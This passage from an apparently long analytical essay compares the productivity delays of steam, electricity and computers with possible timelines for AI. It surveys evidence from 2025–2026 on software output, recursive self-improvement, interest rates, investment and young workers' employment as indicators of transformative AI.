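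*The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) uses one accounting method for all three technologies. Its figures for computers include software, communications equipment and productivity gains in making computers and chips, so they are higher than the estimates for computers alone given earlier.

| Technology | Years | Contribution to growth (percentage points a year) | Share of growth in output per person |
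|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | 1800–30 | 0.01 | 2% |
| Steam, Britain | 1830–60 | 0.26 | 24% |
| Electricity, US | 1899–1929 | 0.56 | 28% |
| Electricity, US | 1919–29 | 0.98 | 47% |
| Computers, US | 1974–90 | 0.69 | 30% |
| Computers, US | 1996–2000 | 1.86 | 56% |

By this measure, when Solow complained that he could not see computers in the productivity statistics, they were already adding more to growth than steam had in the early railway age. Crafts concluded that the real puzzle was why economists had expected so much so soon. Part of the difference between computers and steam arises because American statistics adjust computer prices for rising quality. Without that adjustment, he estimates, the contribution of computers before 1995 would still be far larger than steam's but about the same as electricity's in 1899–1929.

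The length of each delay depends on the start and end points chosen. The table below ends each delay when national or manufacturing productivity first clearly responded.

| Technology | Starting point | Productivity responds | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | Newcomen's engine, 1712 | 1830 | 118 |
| Steam | Watt's patent, 1769 | 1830 | 61 |
| Electricity | Edison's first power station, 1882 | 1919 | 37 |
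| Computers | First commercial computers, 1951 | 1995 | 44 |
| Computers | First microprocessor, 1971 | 1995 | 24 |

The delay for computers is shorter than for electricity only if the count starts with the microprocessor. Ending the count when the contribution reaches 0.2 points a year doesn't show which delay was shorter. Electricity probably passed that level before 1919 and computers no later than the 1970s or 1980s, so both delays were less than about forty years.

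Three cases would be weak evidence for a trend even if everyone agreed on the dates, because three different delays in random order would run from longest to shortest one time in six. The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. A 24-year delay that began with ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would end in 2046, and a 37-year delay would end in 2059.

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, describe an earlier law of acceleration. The historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that the pace of technical progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are largely about the history of technology and only partly about AI itself.

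Crafts expected AI to take less time than steam or electricity. In the University of Sussex's *AI’s emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers* (2021), he cites better science, more spending on research and more developed capital markets. These are better reasons than a trend based on three dates, but science, research spending and capital markets also improved between Edison's time and the 1950s without clearly shortening the delay.

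### Why the gains could take decades

The best-known case for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and reject the idea that it resembles a separate species. They expect its effects to arrive slowly, but say that to call AI normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted by the Berkman Klein Center, 2025).

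In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products built on it, their early use, and the later adaptation of organisations. A language model is an invention, and a code editor that uses it is a product. Each stage has its own limits:

- Developers have to make a capable system reliable enough to sell.
- Users need time to learn what it does well, and safety concerns restrict where they can try it.
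- Firms have to change how they work, and governments may have to change laws.

A better model doesn't remove the later limits. Narayanan also argues that AI has learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn from use. Self-driving cars took decades partly because developers needed experience on real roads but could not let unsafe cars drive freely to get it. His historical comparison is the rebuilding of factories around electric motors.

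In *The impact of artificial intelligence*, Garfinkel (2023) also finds that general purpose technologies usually transform economies gradually and unevenly, but he thinks AI could be an exception. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that a gradual start does not show that AI is like earlier technologies. This is correct, since a technology can spread slowly at first and still have unprecedented effects. But the argument gives no reason to expect the slow period to be short.

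A different argument for delay concerns tasks that machines can't yet do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call them "weak links". (This is Charles Jones of Stanford, not the Benjamin Jones who reviewed Davidson's report.) In their model an economy needs every task, and plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. A simple version with ten tasks is

1/Y = 1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀

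where Y is total output and Y₁ to Y₁₀ are the outputs of the tasks. If each task produces 10 units, total output is 1. Suppose AI improves nine of the tasks and leaves the tenth alone.

| Output of the nine tasks | Total output |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1 |
| Doubled | 1.8 |
| Ten times as high | 5.3 |
| Unlimited | 10 |

Moving workers from the other nine tasks to the tenth would raise the ceiling. If they could all do it as well as the people already there, its output would rise tenfold and the ceiling would be 100. After that, growth would depend on how quickly people improved at that task. Kishtainy's examples of work that could be hard to hand over to machines include cutting hair and soothing a crying toddler.

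Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at individual tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers have. Most of the benefit came from using machines for more tasks. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, total factor productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. The estimates depend on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they used ChatGPT's research tool to judge which tasks firms automated and when.

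They then simulated future growth under two assumptions. If automation continues at the pace of American business as a whole, growth rises to only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy becomes like the computer industry, where automation has been fastest, incomes become infinite, but not until about 2060. Growth accelerates for decades in both simulations because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

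The numbers are preliminary. Both simulations are calibrated to past automation, so they are better evidence about what happens if AI resembles earlier machines than about whether it will. If AI systems learn new tasks faster than the computer industry ever automated them, the weak links could disappear sooner. Forecasts for the next ten years also differ widely. Jones and Tonetti cite Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise annual total factor productivity growth by less than 0.1 percentage points, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who expect it to add 0.7 points.

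The economist Carl Benedikt Frey thinks AI has created a weak link of its own. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, observes that a spreadsheet can spread a user's mistake but does not invent arithmetic. An AI system can produce a convincing legal brief with made-up cases in it, so someone with legal knowledge has to check it. He calls this cost a "verification tax":

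net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking and correcting it

If an AI system saves a lawyer five hours on a draft but the lawyer needs six to check it, the work takes an hour longer than it would have without AI. In 2026, the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with fabricated citations, which opposing counsel found.

Frey cites two studies that show how much the effect of AI tools on productivity varies. In one, an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support workers by about 14%, and novices gained most. In the other, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19% longer with AI tools, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting.

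The second result comes from early-2025 tools, so it is weak evidence about later systems. Checking also takes less work when AI systems make fewer mistakes or a program can test their answers. Frey's argument is stronger for work such as medicine and law, where errors are hard to spot and someone has to answer for them. He also worries that firms will hire fewer junior staff and so have fewer people who can check the machines.

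### Why AI could be faster

Users of AI avoid one of the main causes of the delay in adopting electricity, the cost of scrapping equipment that still works. An office that wants to try an AI system usually already has the computers and internet connection. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, less than three years after its release, according to its maker, OpenAI. AI suppliers do need new data centres and power, but their customers can start using AI before replacing any equipment.

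Unlike electric motors, AI can do some of the reorganising needed to make good use of it. It can draft new procedures, help train staff and write software to connect a firm's records. This could shorten the step that took longest with electricity, when people had to redesign factories themselves. AI probably won't help as much with deciding who is responsible for a mistake, or with persuading managers to give up work their departments control.

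The largest possible difference from earlier technologies is that AI may speed up invention, including the invention of better AI. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the First Industrial Revolution mattered most because it produced a new method of invention, and that AI could do so again. Earlier technologies had some feedback, as when steam engines pumped water out of the mines that supplied their coal, but engineers still had to think of every improvement to the engine.

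### How strongly AI speeds up AI research

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate whether this feedback could sustain itself. More capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable AI. The economists ask whether progress in AI would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power. In their model it would if

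R × E × C > 1

where

- R is the return to research, or how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth of research effort
- E is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point of AI capability
- C is the number of points of capability gained from a given proportional improvement in algorithms.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score the research institute Epoch AI calculates from many tests. Algorithms have improved about threefold a year, meaning that each year developers need about a third as much computing power for the same result. Research effort has also grown about threefold a year, so R is about 1. Based on past models, C appears to be about 6.5. The feedback therefore sustains itself if E is more than 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

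Nobody has measured E directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a rough calculation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Early studies did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, but in 2026 Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. This is below the 15% threshold, which would have required a more than ninefold gain.

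Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high, which would strengthen their conclusion. A twofold gain would be only about 4% per point. The threshold is also uncertain. They cite Anson Ho's estimate that algorithms have improved tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. If that figure is used and nothing else changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, which a true gain of 9% would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

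The available figures don't appear to show self-sustaining feedback, but they can't rule it out. The feedback seems to be getting stronger. When Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff, it judged the models' choices better 50% of the time for models released in 2025 and 64% for one tested in April 2026.

We can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI will repeat earlier delays. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a measure like the reproduction number of an epidemic. The measure is above 1 when each improvement leads to a larger one in the next generation of systems. In this model, it can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration. Progress can also be rapid while it is below 1, for instance because companies keep buying more computers.

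Even strong feedback may not shorten the delay for the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broad skills that make AI useful elsewhere. AI systems might become much better at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, while improving slowly at messier work. Progress could also speed up briefly, then slow once AI has improved the easy parts of an algorithm and the hard parts limit its overall performance. Shortages of computing power or data could also slow progress, as could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

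### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

People have adopted AI faster than firms have. The share of US firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. The bureau later broadened its question to cover any business function, so its newer, higher figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones. Under both versions, a firm counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its operations around AI or one employee has tried a chatbot.

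Ivan Yotzov and co-authors surveyed more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten saw no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, according to Cunningham and colleagues. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or slightly less than half a percentage point a year.

Software is the best place to look for early gains from AI, because programmers adopted it quickly and leave detailed records of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code, and compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers who had not.

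| Measure | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code changes, with tools that complete lines of code | 40% |
| Code changes, after adding interactive coding agents | 140% |
| Code changes, after adding autonomous coding agents | 180% |
| Number of projects, with all three | 50% |
| Software releases, with all three | 30% |

The number of new apps in four large app marketplaces rose moderately, but total app use did not rise. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to work that people still do between writing code and releasing it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25, which means that neither easily replaces the other.

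A rough calculation shows how tight this limit could be. Suppose releases depend on code changes and on everything else people do, with the same elasticity of substitution of 0.25. If 2.8 times as many code changes lead to 1.3 times as many releases, then even an unlimited number of code changes would raise releases by only about 33%. The 30% increase would already be most of the gain available from writing code faster. Further gains would require AI to take over design, testing and review as well.

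This is the clearest evidence so far for the weak-link argument, but it is not evidence of a forty-year delay. Some of the new code may lead to releases later, and some of the effort may be the kind of uncounted investment behind the productivity J-curve. The growth from 40% to 180% across three successive kinds of tools within a few years also shows how quickly one task can change.

The evidence so far fits both a delay of forty years and a delay of ten. In either case, we would expect widespread use and small economic effects four years after ChatGPT, but the two forecasts differ on what should happen next.

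| What to observe | Result that favours a shorter delay | Result that favours a longer delay |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Releases and use of new software catch up with code changes | Code keeps growing but releases and use do not |
| Checking | Experts spend less time checking AI's work in law, medicine and finance, without more errors | Checking time rises along with the amount AI produces |
| Organisation | New firms built around AI take customers from established ones, or older firms reorganise within a few years | Most firms add AI to existing jobs and change little else |
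| AI research | Controlled trials show gains per point of capability above the threshold, and skills improve well beyond programming | Gains stay below the threshold, or only programming and mathematics improve quickly |

Evidence on whether firms are reorganising around AI would be the most informative for the comparison with electricity, because rebuilding factories was the slow step in electrification. The number of AI users would be much less informative, because factory owners bought motors for decades before most of them reorganised.

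## Economic indicators now watched for transformative AI

The economist William Nordhaus (2021) proposed tests for recognising the gains from AI as early as possible. His paper, *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses "singularity" for a point after which improvements in computing and AI make economic growth rise rapidly. He put the threshold at 20% growth a year, below Davidson's 30%.

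### Nordhaus's six tests

In Nordhaus's model, growth can take off only if firms can easily replace labour with capital. Economists measure how easily they can do this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose capital becomes 10% cheaper relative to labour. If the elasticity is 1.5, firms use about 15% more capital per worker, so capital's share of their spending rises. If it is 0.5, they use only about 5% more, so capital's share falls. An economy approaching a singularity should therefore have an elasticity above 1 and a rising capital share.

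| Test | Nordhaus's result | Does Stanford still use it? |
|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour | Ambiguous | No, because regular estimates are hard to make |
| Productivity growth is speeding up | Negative | Yes |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive | Yes |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative | No, because the ratio could move either way |
| Computers and software are a rising share of capital | Positive | Yes |
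| The statistics are missing fast productivity growth | Negative | No, because nobody publishes regular estimates |

Both positive results came from slow trends. When Nordhaus extended them into the future, projected growth took at least a century to reach 20%, and he concluded that the singularity was not near.

Nordhaus had circulated a version of the paper by 2015, long before ChatGPT. One commenter in an online discussion, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, objects that the tests use a small amount of fairly short-term data and depend on strong assumptions about technology. Projecting a share forward at its recent rate of change is also risky, because a small, fast-growing sector adds little to the total at first and much more later, as Britain's modern industries did. The tests were good evidence that no singularity was under way, but weaker evidence that one was a century off.

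### Stanford's Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a similar exercise, the Transformation Tracker, and updates it every month. The tracker expands three of Nordhaus's ideas into 12 US indicators. The table gives the readings for 1 July 2026.

| Evidence of transformation | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
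| Mild | Ten-year real interest rate; computing and communications equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; growth in electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth in output, labour productivity, total factor productivity and energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |
| Contradictory | None |

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab sees no decisive evidence of transformation. Its *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) counts two strong, three mild and seven neutral indicators for May, so one indicator moved up between counts.

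To grade an indicator, the lab compares it with simulated histories:

1. It fits a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, and measures how far the indicator normally strays from the trend and for how long.
2. It simulates many alternative histories with the same trend and the same kind of variation, and refits the trend to each one. This allows for error in the original trend.
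3. It simulates the years after 2019 as if the trend had stopped rising or falling in 2010.
4. It compares the latest one-year average with the simulations. A reading at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence, one between the 80th and 95th is mild, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory.

Because of the third step, an old trend can count as strong evidence of transformation simply by continuing. Suppose an indicator has risen by 0.3 points a year since 1997, with a standard deviation of about 2 points around that trend. By 2026 it would be 4.8 points, or 2.4 standard deviations, above its 2010 level. That is well past the 95th percentile, even though the trend has not changed. The indicator would be neutral if it were measured against the extended trend.

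The lab notes that both strong readings continue a historical upward trend. It deliberately chose a method that counts a persistent trend as evidence. That is reasonable for judging whether the economy is moving in the right direction for a transformation, but neither reading shows that AI has changed anything.

Together, the six mild or strong readings are weaker evidence of an AI effect than they appear. If AI had no effect and the 12 indicators were independent and had no trends, two or three would be mild or strong by chance, and six or more would be mild or strong about 2% of the time. But several indicators have long-standing trends, and three of the six concern computers and software, so they tend to move together.

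In Britain, land's share of income fell before growth clearly picked up, which is some reason to watch factor shares. But capital's share nearly doubled by 1860 while growth reached only about 1% a year, so a rising capital share doesn't imply explosive growth.

The supply-chain measures better suit the comparison between scarce land and scarce labour. They track the share of each dollar spent on a product that goes to capital instead of workers along its whole supply chain. At 100%, machines would be making machines without human labour. In electronics this share is flat or slightly falling, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. This is evidence against self-reproducing production in 2026, though electronics manufacturing includes much besides AI hardware.

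### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

Recent productivity figures look better than the tracker's neutral grade suggests. Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, estimated that US output per hour grew by about 2.7% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. His estimate followed a revision that cut the number of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, which meant that output had kept growing with fewer workers than statisticians first thought.

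Imas had written that AI's gains were not yet visible in national figures, but in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* he thought, as of March 2026 and after the latest revisions, that they were starting to appear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* still calls the national evidence "early and mixed".

Robert Gordon, who was sceptical of the 1990s computer boom, bet Brynjolfsson in 2020 that productivity growth would average less than 1.8% a year through the decade. According to Kelly Education's *Technology & innovation*, growth has averaged more than 2% and Gordon expects to lose. His losing would not establish whether AI caused the growth, since the average includes almost three years before ChatGPT.

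The closest precedent is the 1990s boom, when statisticians revised productivity growth up for some years and down for others. If productivity growth really has risen from 1.4% to 2.7%, the detection formula implies that it would take about five years to have a 50% chance of confirming the rise.

### What interest rates should do

Interest rates could give an earlier warning, because investors set them according to what they expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and the EMH is the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that prices reflect available information.)

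People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them more interest. People who fear that AI will kill everyone also have less reason to save. Leaving out uncertainty about growth, the standard formula is

r = ρ + δ + γ × g

where

- r is the real interest rate
- ρ is impatience, or how much people prefer consumption now to the same consumption in a year
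- δ is the yearly probability of human extinction
- g is the expected growth of consumption per person
- γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

With impatience of 1%, no extinction risk, γ of 1 and growth of 2%, the rate is 3%. If everyone became certain of 10% growth, it would rise to 11%.

Investors are not certain, however, and that weakens the signal considerably. A bond is worth nothing to its owner if humanity is extinct when it pays out, and almost nothing if everyone is so rich that the money no longer matters. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Pricing Transformative AI*, call these outcomes "doom" and "bliss" and show that they have the same effect on bond prices. If p is the probability that either one arrives before a bond pays out in h years, their formula implies that it adds roughly

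−ln(1 − p) ÷ h

to the yearly interest rate.

| Probability of "doom" or "bliss" before the bond pays out | Added to a 10-year rate (percentage points) | Added to a 30-year rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

If the ten-year rate is ordinary, investors therefore probably don't expect an even chance of either outcome within the decade. But a 10% chance within thirty years would add only 0.4 percentage points to the rate, too little to distinguish from the effects of changes in government borrowing or central-bank policy.

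Chow and colleagues observed that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, and suggested that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly underestimating it. The Railway Mania gives some support to the second explanation, because its investors seem to have looked only about two years ahead. Rates have since risen, and Stanford describes the ten-year real rate as elevated but not decisively outside its historical range.

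### Whether interest rates have followed growth

Evidence that interest rates follow growth is mixed. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) reports that Chow and colleagues' 2026 version finds higher medium-term real rates in countries where people expected faster growth and where faster growth followed. Earlier studies, which used shorter-term rates or other measures of inflation, found a weak or negative relationship.

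The historical evidence for interest rates as a signal is also weak. British government bonds yielded only 3% in 1844, after growth had clearly sped up. Growth had risen by less than a percentage point, so the formula implies only a small increase in rates, which wars and harvests could easily hide. In the United States before 2010, forecasters' expected real rates tended to fall when their productivity forecasts rose. Interest rates might respond clearly to an expected jump to 30% growth, but we can't test that against any past revolution.

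### How bond prices respond to new AI models

Andrews and Farboodi tested whether news about AI moves interest rates. In the latest version of their paper (July 2026), they examined US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall began before the releases, perhaps because outside experts had early access to some models.

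To test whether the falls were due to chance, the study randomly reassigned the release dates within each year and calculated how often the random dates gave an equally large fall. It also compared the releases with central-bank meetings and other economic news, and repeated the test without the one, two or three most influential releases. The falls were statistically significant at many maturities.

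They then sorted the releases using Metaculus, a website where the public makes forecasts. A release counted as good news about AI progress if forecasters moved their expected date for general AI earlier. Yields fell mainly after good news, which is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument implies if faster AI progress means faster growth or a greater risk of extinction.

In a simple version of the formula with γ equal to 2, the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Alternatively, it lowered the yearly probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Either would be a strange response to good news about AI, and economists have proposed several other explanations:

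- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving the people who buy safe bonds poorer. In the model by Caleb Maresca that Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) summarises, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero.
- The gains may go to wealthy households that save much of their income and therefore buy more bonds.
- Faster growth would bring in more tax revenue and make government debt safer. Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with a third co-author, suggest that falling yields may therefore be consistent with optimism about AI.

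*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that AI would raise interest rates before it arrived. In that model, wealthier households would control more of the AI that replaces workers, so people compete to build up wealth beforehand. Whether rates rise or fall depends on who owns what, which we can't infer from interest rates. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) finds that yields fall after companies release closed models but rise after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

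Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises another objection, that economic growth can take different forms. For example, if growth brings new medicines and better products instead of more of the same goods, a dollar may be more useful in the future than today, and people would have reason to save more.

The bond studies are fairly good evidence that investors take AI seriously enough to trade on it. But if good news about AI can push interest rates up or down, forecasters should give little weight to the tracker's mild interest-rate reading, or to the low rates of 2022 as evidence against transformative AI.

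### Kokotajlo's argument that output data come too late

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that world output is the wrong thing to watch, even if statisticians measure it perfectly. He cares most about the point of no return, after which people can do little to change how the arrival of powerful AI turns out. That point could come while growth still looks normal, for example if a developer used very capable systems in its own research before many other firms had them.

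He used the Industrial Revolution as an example. By his figures, world output grew 0.40% a year between 1650 and 1700. He thought this was the first time, leaving aside a spurt before 1350, that an observer could reasonably have suspected a new, faster kind of growth, and that the point of no return had already passed by then.

A critic replied that growth between 1000 and 1500 was already unusually fast compared with earlier millennia, so an alert observer would have had some warning. The critic compared this to a modern scenario in which US output doubles in 15 years and then again in seven, with events becoming obviously strange during the second doubling. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. However, nobody in 1700 had these growth figures, and Garfinkel's objections to early population estimates also apply to them.

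His main argument does not depend on that example. Economists could confirm a five-point jump in growth within a year, but governments might need to act before the jump. Forecasters therefore need measures that change earlier, even if they give more false alarms.

### Milestones and task lengths

One way to choose such measures, described in Cremer and Whittlestone's *Canaries in Technology Mines*, is to ask experts to list milestones on the way to advanced AI and map which ones depend on which others. Cremer and Whittlestone call a milestone that supports several others a "canary", after the birds that warned miners of gas. The ability to learn from a few examples would be a canary if experts thought that robots, scientific assistants and automated managers all required it.

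The method makes experts say in advance what would change their minds, so they can't change the criteria afterwards. But the map depends on their theory of how AI will develop, and AI systems may develop differently. Even the right technical milestone can be a poor guide to economic timing. With electric power, engineers understood the benefits of separate motors about two decades before national productivity rose.

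METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks, mostly in software, that an AI system can complete half the time. Length here means the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. In May 2026 it estimated 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview, about eight doublings from GPT-4 in three years.

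METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks, so the measure is now least precise in the range of most interest. Like the computing trends of the 1960s, which forecasters predicted much better than anything else, it is based on working systems rather than promises. But it doesn't measure economic effects, which can lag far behind, as Demirer and colleagues found with software releases.

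### AI investment and revenue

Companies are spending as though they expect very large profits. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double. Wachter and Wachter argue that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match, so the spending reveals what managers believe. Andrews and Farboodi summarise the result as high expected growth with large uncertainty. Taken at face value, investment points to faster growth, while the simplest reading of bond yields points to slower growth.

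Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* gives a later count that covers only those four firms. Their planned spending equals about 2.4% of US GDP, though some of it is abroad or unrelated to AI. By comparison, British railway investment reached 7.3% of GDP in 1847.

Lardner's approach to railway revenue works here too. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and investors want a 10% return. To pay for $725 billion of investment, the firms would need roughly $220 billion a year after running costs, with about $145 billion to replace the equipment and $73 billion in profit. Each further year of spending at that level would add a similar amount.

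Reuters, citing a source, reported that Anthropic's annual revenue run rate had passed $65 billion by the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). Together, the two figures come to about $135 billion a year before running costs.

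Forecasters can track this gap, but it doesn't prove that the firms have overinvested. AI revenue is growing very fast, and the same equipment also supports the firms' advertising and cloud computing businesses. If AI revenue stopped growing well short of the level needed to justify the investment, the boom would look like a false signal about profits, as in 1845. The technology could still matter a great deal, as railways did.

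### Young workers in exposed jobs

Employment figures can show which workers AI is affecting well before total employment changes. A Stanford lab tracks 25,000 firms that use the payroll company ADP. These firms employed 4.6 million workers with known occupations in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The lab ranks more than 730 occupations by how much of the work AI could help with or do.

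| Change in employment since November 2022 (% a year) | Most exposed jobs | Least exposed jobs |
|---|---|---|
| All ages | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Ages 22–25 | −3.8 | +2.0 |

For young workers, these rates add up to a gap of about 18% by April 2026. The lab's August notice, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers Has Widened to 19%*, reports a similar figure from a larger dataset. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people hand whole tasks to AI, and the lab found no such pattern in jobs where people mainly work alongside it.

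This would hardly show in national employment figures. Workers aged 22–25 made up 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed fifth of occupations held 38% of its workers. If young workers are spread across occupations like everyone else, the affected group is less than 3% of the sample. Britain's handloom weavers were also a small part of the workforce when the power loom ruined them.

Researchers still disagree about whether AI caused the gap. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger find that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI relative to firms that did not, which supports a causal link. In Denmark, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard find the same pattern by age but no connection with whether a worker's firm encouraged AI use. Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Another study suggests that some of the trends may have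 begun before ChatGPT.

The ranking of jobs by exposure to AI is also uncertain. *'We are driving in the fog'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared five measures of exposure. Some measure what workers do with AI, while others estimate what it could do. The measures differ most for the jobs that people consider most at risk, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers.

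The Triple Revolution committee blamed machines for unemployment that came largely from weak demand. The Stanford figures are better evidence than the committee had, because they compare similar workers in different jobs during the same years. They point to a real problem for young workers in some occupations, but they are not yet good evidence that AI is reducing employment overall.

### The economists' statement of July 2026

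On 13 July 2026, more than 200 economists, including 16 Nobel laureates and the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic, published a short statement called *We Must Act Now*. It makes three points:

- AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.
- This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time, with both large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards possible.
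- Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the change and steer AI towards helping people.

Anton Korinek, one of the organisers, compared economists' position to driving in fog. Daron Acemoglu, who had forecast that AI would add very little to productivity growth, also signed.

His signature shows how little the statement commits anyone to. Its wording relies on "may" and "could", which are compatible with almost any forecast, and it includes no probabilities or new data. The Triple Revolution memorandum also had famous signatories, but it claimed that the transformation was already under way. The 2026 economists' claim is more careful and much harder to test. Their statement is good evidence that many economists now consider transformative AI possible enough to prepare for, but it is almost no help in forecasting when such AI might arrive.
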